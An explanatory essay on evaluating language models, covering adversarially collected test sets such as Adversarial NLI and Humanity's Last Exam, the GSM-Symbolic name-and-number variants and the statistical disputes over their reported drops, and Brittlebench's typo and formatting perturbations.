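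| RoBERTa | same | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet | same | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

The tests stayed hard for at least two years. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of newer models on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest versions of DeBERTa did better than guessing.

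In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues turned the procedure into an open-source website. It hosts several language tasks, and for each one people try, over a series of rounds, to write examples that the best current models get wrong. The test is meant to change along with the models, because new models often pass estimates of human performance on a fixed test within a few years.

### Zero by construction

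BERT's score of 0% on round 1 shows only that people found 1,000 pairs it gets wrong. Bowman argues that any model that makes errors will score zero on a test built only from those errors, whether it is normally right half the time or 99.9% of the time. A second model that resembles the first will make many of the same errors, so it will also score low, however good it is.

If $h$ is the model used for collection and $g$ is another model, then $g$'s expected score on a representative sample of $h$'s errors is

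$$\Pr(g \text{ right} \mid h \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{both wrong})}{\Pr(h \text{ wrong})}.$$

Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 20 of the questions they get wrong are the same. On a test made of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. On a test made of B's errors, the scores are reversed. If the models shared 90 errors instead, B would score 10% on A's errors. B's accuracy on the full 1,000 questions is 90% in both cases, so the drop from 80% to 10% reflects only how much its errors overlap with A's.

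In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about the same pool of Wikipedia passages in different ways. One group tried to write questions that BERT would get wrong and earned 15 cents extra for each success. Another group targeted ELECTRA, a similar model, and a third wrote without a model. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. BERT and RoBERTa had both been trained on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, an existing collection.

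| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| From Natural Questions | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Written without a model | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 0.0% | 7.3% |

RoBERTa's score falls by 66 points from the first row to the last. It loses about 41 of those points because the crowdworkers' questions differed from those in Natural Questions, even when the writers weren't trying to fool BERT. Trying to fool BERT accounts for another 4 points, and keeping only the questions that succeeded accounts for 21. RoBERTa shares most of BERT's errors, so it also does poorly on the questions selected for fooling BERT. On F1, which gives partial credit, the two models score about the same on the last set (17.1 and 16.7).

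Finally, Bowman argues that annotators often disagree about a label because their judgements differ, not because they are careless. Even a careful person will therefore differ from the majority on some items, as one checker did about the melee weapons. That person would score 0% on a test made only of those items. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

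Disagreement over labels probably explains little of the low scores on Adversarial NLI itself. When an expert examined 500 items from each round, only 3 to 4% seemed ambiguous or had a debatable label. The larger problem, which readers often overlook, is that the items were selected because a model got them wrong. Bowman cites a 2020 paper that uses these results to claim that language models ignore negation, and another that treats them as evidence that numerical reasoning is difficult for models. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state whether the testers had set out to trick that model or a similar one.

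### Can such tests still rank models?

A test could give misleadingly low scores and still rank models correctly. Bowman treats ranking as a separate question, and the results of Adversarial NLI give some reason to doubt rankings from examples written to fool a particular model. With the same training data, RoBERTa was 4 points ahead of BERT on MultiNLI. It was 48 points ahead on round 1 of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool BERT, but 3.5 points behind on round 2 and 6.7 behind on round 3, both of which they wrote to fool RoBERTa.

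Phang and colleagues studied the effect on a larger scale with AFLite, a program that makes an existing test harder by removing easy items. No one writes anything new. AFLite first uses a chosen model, the filter, to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains $m$ simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and has them label the test items. The predictability of item $i$, whose correct label is $y_i$, is

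$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{c_j(i) = y_i\},$$

where $c_j(i)$ is the label from classifier $j$. The program deletes the test items whose predictability reaches a set threshold, deletes the most predictable training items as well, and repeats the process until few training items qualify.

Phang and colleagues used eighteen models as filters on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, then scored all eighteen on every filtered test. Stronger filters generally produced harder tests. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%.

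The order of the models changed with the filter. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places. The order was also unstable among models unrelated to the filter, though some of this may be random variation. On MultiNLI, the strongest filters left eighteen models within a range of about ten points, so neighbouring models were on average 0.6 points apart. If a filtered test had 1,000 items, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to reorder them. On the common-sense tests, where most scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher.

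Filtering also favoured disputed items. Five people had labelled each item in the SNLI and MultiNLI tests, and the stronger the filter, the less the labellers agreed about the items that remained. So the models' ranking depended increasingly on questions that people answered differently. Phang and colleagues don't reject such items, but they think a fair test would have models predict how people's answers divide, instead of marking one answer as correct.

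These results come mainly from automatic filtering. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about examples that people write to fool a model, because very few collections include examples written against different models. They recommend testing many models and never judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

### Training on questions that fooled a model

Adversarial collection also supplies training data, and Nie and colleagues hoped that training on each round's examples would fix the weaknesses those examples had exposed. When they replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal number of adversarial examples, its accuracy on round 1 rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed (92.5% to 92.3%).

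Kaushik and colleagues found a less favourable result on tests from other sources. Their study took seven months, cost about \$50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions. It assigned writers to groups at random, so any consistent difference between the groups' questions must come from how each group was asked to write. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on 11,300 questions of each kind.

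| Test | Successes only | Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | Written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Adversarial training helped on the first two tests, which were also collected adversarially, and hurt on the other three. BERT showed a similar pattern. It did significantly better on nine of twelve outside tests when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it, and the gain was more than ten points on six of them.

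Questions that had fooled BERT were also mostly worse for training than a random selection from the same writers. One likely reason is that they were less varied. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little to gain from asking about them.

The two studies differ in task, result and what they measured. Nie and colleagues kept SNLI and MultiNLI in RoBERTa's training data, so there was no reason to expect it to get worse at them. Kaushik and colleagues' outside tests used material the model hadn't trained on, and their writers completed only one round. Phang and colleagues cite later work in which training on many successive rounds gave better results.

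### The case for collecting errors

People who build these tests point out that ordinary ones quickly become too easy. GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, needed a harder successor soon after BERT appeared. If models master Adversarial NLI, researchers can collect another round of examples that the new models get wrong.

Adversarial collection is also an efficient way to find errors. RoBERTa gets 92.6% of SNLI's test right, so a researcher would need about 13,500 randomly chosen pairs to find 1,000 errors, and all of them would concern photo captions. Writers can look for weaknesses that captions don't test. The expert examined 500 items per round, and an average of 58% required outside knowledge or reasoning from facts, such as knowing that Rwanda has no coast. Round 1 items involved numbers and quantities 38% of the time, and round 3 items did so far less often. These percentages depend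 on what writers chose to try and don't show how often a model makes each error in ordinary use. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labeled all the development items by hand according to the kinds of inference they require, so that researchers can see which kinds are hardest for which models.

The share of hypotheses written during collection that cause a confirmed error is more useful than the final score because it also counts failed attempts, so the selection of examples doesn't determine it in advance. On Wikipedia premises, this share fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3. The first drop is hard to interpret because writers were allowed more tries from round 2 on, which adds failed attempts to the count. The limit was the same in rounds 2 and 3, so the smaller second drop is better evidence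 that the model had become harder to fool, provided the writers were equally skilled.

### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best-known current test of this kind, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked experts rather than crowdworkers to write questions that models couldn't answer. They collected 2,500 questions on over a hundred subjects, from category theory to the bones in a hummingbird's tail. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for \$500,000 in prizes.

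Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without pictures also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers then chose among them.

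| Model | Used in screening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

The screening models scored above zero because a model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little, but they still take the scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The scores don't measure the size of that gap, because the screening had already removed the questions that models could answer. An expert in one field might also do badly on questions from the other hundred fields.

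The low scores do show that experts could still write thousands of checkable questions that defeated all the leading models tried. The difficulty also wasn't limited to the models used for screening, since Grok 2 wasn't one of them and still scored only 3.0%. In the example with models A and B, B scored 80% on A's errors because the two failed on different questions. Here the contributors had to write questions that several models all failed, which leaves fewer questions that depend on one model's quirks.

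Screening also tends to concentrate mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, and the question will pass. Let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, and $a$ the share of sound questions that at least one model answers correctly. If questions with wrong answers always pass, their share after screening is

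$$e' = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

With invented figures of $e = 5\%$ and $a = 80\%$, the share rises to 21%. Expert review should remove some of these wrong answers, but Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two later audits, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. A model with perfect knowledge might therefore score well below 100%, although not every disagreement is an error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later recheck, examined the questions that failed its first review and reports many more invalid or uncertain answers and explanations than faulty question texts, as one would expect if wrong answers had slipped through the screening.

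The table covers models from 2024 and early 2025. Phan and colleagues expected its scores to become outdated quickly and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. A newer model has some advantage because it wasn't used to screen the questions, but this advantage is probably small, judging by Grok 2's score. A rise to 50% would therefore be mostly real improvement, unless the model had been trained on the published questions. Phan and colleagues kept a separate set of questions private to check for that.

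## New names and numbers in school mathematics problems

When a test's questions are public, researchers can change the names and numbers in them so that a memorised answer no longer fits. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and also added irrelevant clauses to the problems.

GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and they require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates and generated 50 variants from each. The resulting test, GSM-Symbolic, has 5,000 questions, divided into 50 sets that each contain one variant of each original question. The researchers ran it on 25 models, from small open ones with two billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview.

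### One template and two variants

In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is $62 - (31 + 8 + 9) = 14$.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this question into a template with blanks for the name, the relative and the numbers. A program fills the blanks at random within fixed ranges, and the counts of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total.

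| Version | Name and relative | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie, nephew | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant from the test | Valeria, nephew | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Invented variant | Maria, cousin | 24 | 66 | 15 | 230 | 125 |

These changes alter the correct answer but not the method of finding it. A model that had memorised "14" would get both variants wrong.

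A wrong answer can also have other causes. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, added Valeria's first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total, 238, from the 158 toys instead of the other way around, got −80 and replied that the problem contained an error. The first mistake was in arithmetic and the second in method, but together they are scored as one wrong answer.

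### The reported drops

The table compares accuracy on the 100 originals with average accuracy on the 50 sets of variants, for eight of the models.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | −11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
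| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' full results, 22 models did worse on the variants and three did better, although they write that all of them did worse. The most extreme figures, a loss of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B and a gain of 13.6 for Llama 3 8B, are probably mistakes. Each model has exactly the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version, even though the two versions' scores on the original problems differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran both models again in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found that Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6.

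Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in the problems lowered the models' average scores much more than changing only the names did.

### Memorised questions or no general method

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original test questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores on those questions too high. They also conclude more broadly that language models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than recalling a solution or imitating a familiar one.

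A model that has memorised a test question may also know how to solve it. If a model has memorised some answers, its score on the variants is a better estimate of its ability than its score on the original questions. Gemma 2 9B solved 79% of the variants, and it can't have memorised the answers because a program had only just generated the questions. It must have had a method that worked for many different numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues would call this matching an abstract pattern.

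The difference between the effects of changing names and changing numbers is consistent with memorisation, because a memorised answer is still correct when only the names change. But the same difference would also appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also cite the variation in scores between sets of variants as evidence that the models don't reason logically. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although all the sets require the same steps. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that any solver that makes occasional slips will score differently on different sets. If Gemma 2 9B had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the actual figure was 3. With a standard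 deviation of 3, the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 13 points apart by chance.

### How much of a drop chance can produce

Chance also affects the score on the originals. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points. Another 100 questions of the same kind could well have given 76% or 84%, but a result outside the range from 72% to 88% would occur only about one time in twenty.

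Mirzadeh and colleagues tested drops such as Mathstral's, from 80% to 74%, with a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with a fixed number, here 80. Mathstral's 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the standard error of their average was $3.5/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.5 points. The 6-point drop is twelve times the standard error, so the result is highly significant. They report significant differences for nearly all the models they tested this way, except GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

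Ivanova and colleagues object that the comparison needs a two-sample test, because both sets of data have sampling error. The t-test treats the 80% as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 4 points. When that error is included, the 6-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

Mathstral scored lower on these variants than on these 100 originals. Its score on the originals is an uncertain measure of its ability, because each original is just one of the many questions that its template could have produced.

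Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately with a method that allows for error on both sides. Only Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B depend on those models' doubtful scores.

They then looked for a general trend, using only seven reasonably independent models because models from one family tend to make similar errors. The overall drop was just significant when they used the largest model from each family ($p = 0.047$), but not when they used the smallest ($p = 0.078$). A $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its $p$-value is below 0.05.

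### The reply in the revised paper

In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they reject treating each answer as a toss of a weighted coin.

They illustrate this with a pupil who takes a test of ten primary-school and ten secondary-school questions. The pupil can do all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, and scores 50% every time. Treating each answer as the toss of a fair coin would predict scores that vary from test to test, but this pupil's never would. In the same way, they argue, a model that truly understands a question should also get it right after a change of names, so that

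$$\Pr(\text{variant right} \mid \text{original right}) = 1.$$

Gemma 2 9B fell short of this standard when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names. This shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that the average drop was real. A model could get one version of a question right and another wrong without doing any worse on the variants overall. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also make slips, which they believe are extremely rare on such simple problems, but they report no human scores.

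### Comparing each variant with its own original

The pupil example also shows why it helps to pair each original question with its own variants. Some questions are easy for a model in every version, and others are always too hard. These differences in difficulty increase the ordinary standard error but cancel out in a paired comparison.

Suppose Mathstral's results had come from three kinds of template:

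| Templates | Original right | Variants right |
|---|---|---|
| 64 easy | all 64 | always |
| 16 hard | none | never |
| 20 in between | 16 of the 20 | half the time |

The model gets $64 + 16 = 80$ originals right and averages $64 + 10 = 74$ on the variants, as Mathstral did. For each template $i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the model solved the original and 0 if not, and let $s_i$ be the share of variants it solved. The difference $d_i = o_i - s_i$ is 0 for 80 templates, 0.5 for 16 and −0.5 for 4. The average difference is still 6 points, but its standard error is now

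$$\frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt{100}} \approx \frac{0.22}{10},$$

or 2.2 points instead of 4. The drop is now 2.8 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Ivanova and colleagues could not make this calculation because the original paper gave no results for individual questions, so their test may have missed some real drops.

### A mixed model of 20 language models

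Długosz and colleagues ran the test again on 20 of the 25 models, which gave them the missing results. They analysed these with a mixed model, a statistical method that can allow for some questions being harder than others. It gives every template its own baseline difficulty and estimates a single effect of changing the names and numbers, which all the templates share. In symbols,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta v + u_t,$$

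where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and $u_t$ is the baseline for template $t$. Statisticians call $u_t$ a random effect because they treat the 100 templates as a random sample of possible questions. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of these random effects with the fixed effect $\beta$. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

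The result is usually given as an odds ratio, $e^\beta$. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For Phi-2 the odds ratio was 0.23, so if the model has a 50% chance of solving an original problem (odds of 1), it has a 19% chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.23).

Eight models had a significant drop.

| Model | Originals | Variants | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
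| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 |

Twenty tests at the 0.05 level will produce one false alarm on average even if no model has a real drop. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only Phi-2's result remained significant.

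That doesn't mean the other models did equally well on both versions. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, slightly more than Mathstral, but its $p$-value was 0.078. With only 100 originals, the test can easily miss a drop of this size. Altogether, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The results aren't independent, since all the models answered the same questions, but they suggest that the originals were somewhat easier for these models. That could be because the models had trained on the originals or because the originals had smaller numbers.

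The rerun also shows how much scores depend on details of the set-up. Gemma 2 2B got 46% of the original problems right in the first study and 24% in the rerun, a gap larger than almost any drop that either study reports. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the cause is changes in the published model files or small differences in the prompts.

### Four other prompt formats

For the eight models with significant drops, Długosz and colleagues then varied the eight solved examples that come before each question. One version reworded the solutions, and another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In two further versions the examples were short Python programs, one plain and one with the same three-part structure. With these examples, the model also had to write a program, and a computer ran it to do the arithmetic instead of the model.

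Each cell gives accuracy on the originals, then on the variants.

| Solved examples | Phi-2 | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma 2 9B | Mathstral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 39.7 | 87.0 / 79.4 | 69.0 / 61.1 | 82.0 / 75.1 |
| Reworded | 45.0 / 37.0 | 73.0 / 72.8 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 73.0 / 68.7 |
| With headings | 63.0 / 46.0 | 77.0 / 76.2 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 78.0 / 77.7 |
| Python | 63.0 / 66.6 | 81.0 / 76.6 | 68.0 / 65.8 | 75.0 / 78.9 |
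| Python with structure | 66.0 / 63.8 | 83.0 / 80.1 | 68.0 / 67.9 | 78.0 / 79.6 |

Phi-2 had the largest drop with the standard examples, but no drop when it wrote programs. Its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed. It could therefore work out which calculations a variant needed about as often as for an original, but often got the arithmetic wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the view that it had no general method for these problems.

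For five of the eight models (Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1), the drop was not significant with any of the four new formats. It had almost disappeared in some cases, such as Mathstral with the headings. Other drops were larger but still too small to distinguish from chance, such as the 5.5 points Gemma 2 9B lost with the reworded examples. Llama 3 8B got only 21% of the originals right with the reworded examples and often gave no answer, so the lack of a significant drop there is little evidence about its mathematical ability.

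Phi-3.5-mini's results may reflect memorisation. With the reworded examples, its score fell by 14 points on the originals but by less than 7 on the variants. This might happen if the model had trained on the original questions in their usual format, so that the standard wording gave it extra help with them. The evidence is weak because the score on the originals is again based on 100 questions.

### Larger numbers in the variants

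Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges for the numbers that they considered close to those in GSM8K. But the ranges in the toy template exclude the original question, in which Sophie has 62 toys in total and the answer is 14 balls. The template requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how this affects the arithmetic by giving two models simple addition problems and using the results to calculate how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. Phi-3.5-mini would do so 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop in the first study. The difference for Llama 3 8B Instruct was only 0.8 points, and the estimate covers just one of the 100 templates.

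Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of number ranges by checking the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers. The model got 98.9% of the equations right in GSM8K and 98.3% in GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy on the variants by about 2.3 points, less than a third of the model's 7.9-point drop.

Długosz and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic to compare all the whole numbers written as digits in the original questions with those in the variants. The statistic is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of numbers at or below any given value. It was 0.12, which means that at the value where the sets differed most, the share was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants, far more than chance would explain.

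They then gave every question a score for the size of its numbers,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n,$$

which rises by one when a number becomes ten times as large. Sophie's question scores 5.1 and Valeria's 7.4. Adding this score to the mixed model separates the effect of larger numbers from any other effect of the variants. The table gives the odds ratio for variants before and after this step, and a value of 1 would mean no effect.

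| Model | Before | After | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |

Four of the eight drops lost statistical significance, but larger numbers don't fully explain all four. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved about halfway towards no effect. Gemma 2B's barely changed, and it lost significance mainly because the estimate is uncertain.

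Długosz and colleagues don't count arithmetic slips as failures of reasoning, and neither do Ivanova and colleagues. But the two kinds of error aren't always easy to separate. Długosz and colleagues cite GSM-Ranges, a 2025 test that puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems. The larger numbers often led models to set up the wrong calculation, which a calculator would not have fixed.

The rerun did not include proprietary models or any model with more than 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o and o1-mini had shown almost no drop in the first study, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' broad conclusion was least well supported for the strongest models they tested.

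### When the solution needs extra steps

New numbers don't change the method for solving a problem, but Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions that need a longer solution. In one template, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost $6 + 25 = 31$ dollars. Adding a clause that lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the cost to \$24. Adding a second clause that takes 25% off any bill over \$10 reduces it further to \$18.

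| Model | One clause fewer | Main set | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The smaller models lost far more accuracy here than they had with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the increasingly steep fall as a sign of pattern matching, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that each extra calculation is another chance for error. If each step independently succeeds with probability $q$, a solution with $k$ steps succeeds with probability $q^k$, even when the model has chosen the right steps.

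This explains some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. If the error rate per step were constant and each clause added one step, each clause would remove the same proportion of the correct answers. Phi-3.5-mini kept 94% of its accuracy between the problems with one clause fewer and the main set, then 79% of the remainder when one clause was added and 69% of what was left when a second was added. Either later steps were harder for it or some clauses added several steps, as the extra price in the phone problem does.

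Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from templates that were not in the test. The model improved slightly on new problems with one extra clause but did worse on problems with two.

Lower scores on longer problems are less surprising than lower scores after a change of numbers, because people would also find longer problems harder. The comparison between models is more informative. On the main set, o1-preview scored about 11 points higher than Phi-3.5-mini, and with two extra clauses the gap was 49 points. Adding clauses therefore separated these models much better than changing the numbers did.

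### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the variants, mainly as a baseline for new problems with irrelevant clauses. An audit removed clauses that a reader could take as relevant. The remaining clauses lowered scores by at most two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models, but adds that reliable school arithmetic does not prove ability in advanced mathematics.

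A high score on GSM-Symbolic is also less informative than it was in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues published the templates and all the generated questions, so newer models may have trained on them. Anyone can use the templates to generate questions with new numbers, which would reveal whether a model had memorised answers, but not whether it had learned how to solve only these 100 templates.

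## Reworded and mistyped prompts for large language models

Typing errors and paraphrases shouldn't change the correct answer to a question, unlike new numbers in a maths problem. Researchers now add such errors and paraphrases to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to compare large language models. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) give an altered question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". Most readers could still answer it, even though "when" has become another real word, "which".

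Two studies disagree about how much such changes matter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports performance drops of up to about 21% (revised in October from 12%) and concludes that even leading models are sensitive to surface changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

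### What Brittlebench changes

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, the ARC science questions and the graduate-level GPQA. Their changes fall into four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typing errors, missing common words, extra spaces, and split or merged words
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
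- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-4o

The typing errors are dense, since each word has a 50% chance of getting one. Equations stay intact.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes still had the same answers. It found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, for instance because splitting "greater than" had obscured a comparison. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and the model's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time.

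This 99.8% pass rate means that the questions were still answerable, a looser standard than keeping the exact meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether a similar group of word-level edits preserved the meaning, and 74% passed. Tran's software is a catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families. Older toolkits include TextAttack, NL-Augmenter and AugLy, which supplies Brittlebench's typing errors. Tran argues that researchers keep writing their own versions of the same change, and that small differences between these versions make results hard to compare. For results to be comparable, the error rate also has to match. Kodavali and Singh, for example, alter 10%, 30% or 50% of the words.

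### Average drops and the worst change

The table shows the average drop across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. The prompts contained no solved examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
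| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The headline drop of about 21% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of these models, when the prompt was in quotation marks. Its accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87%, a loss of 21.61 percentage points, or about half of its correct answers.

Each figure in the table is for the most harmful change in its group. The separate results for the six word-level changes show how much this choice affects the figures.

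| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Common words removed | 4.56 | 8.34 |
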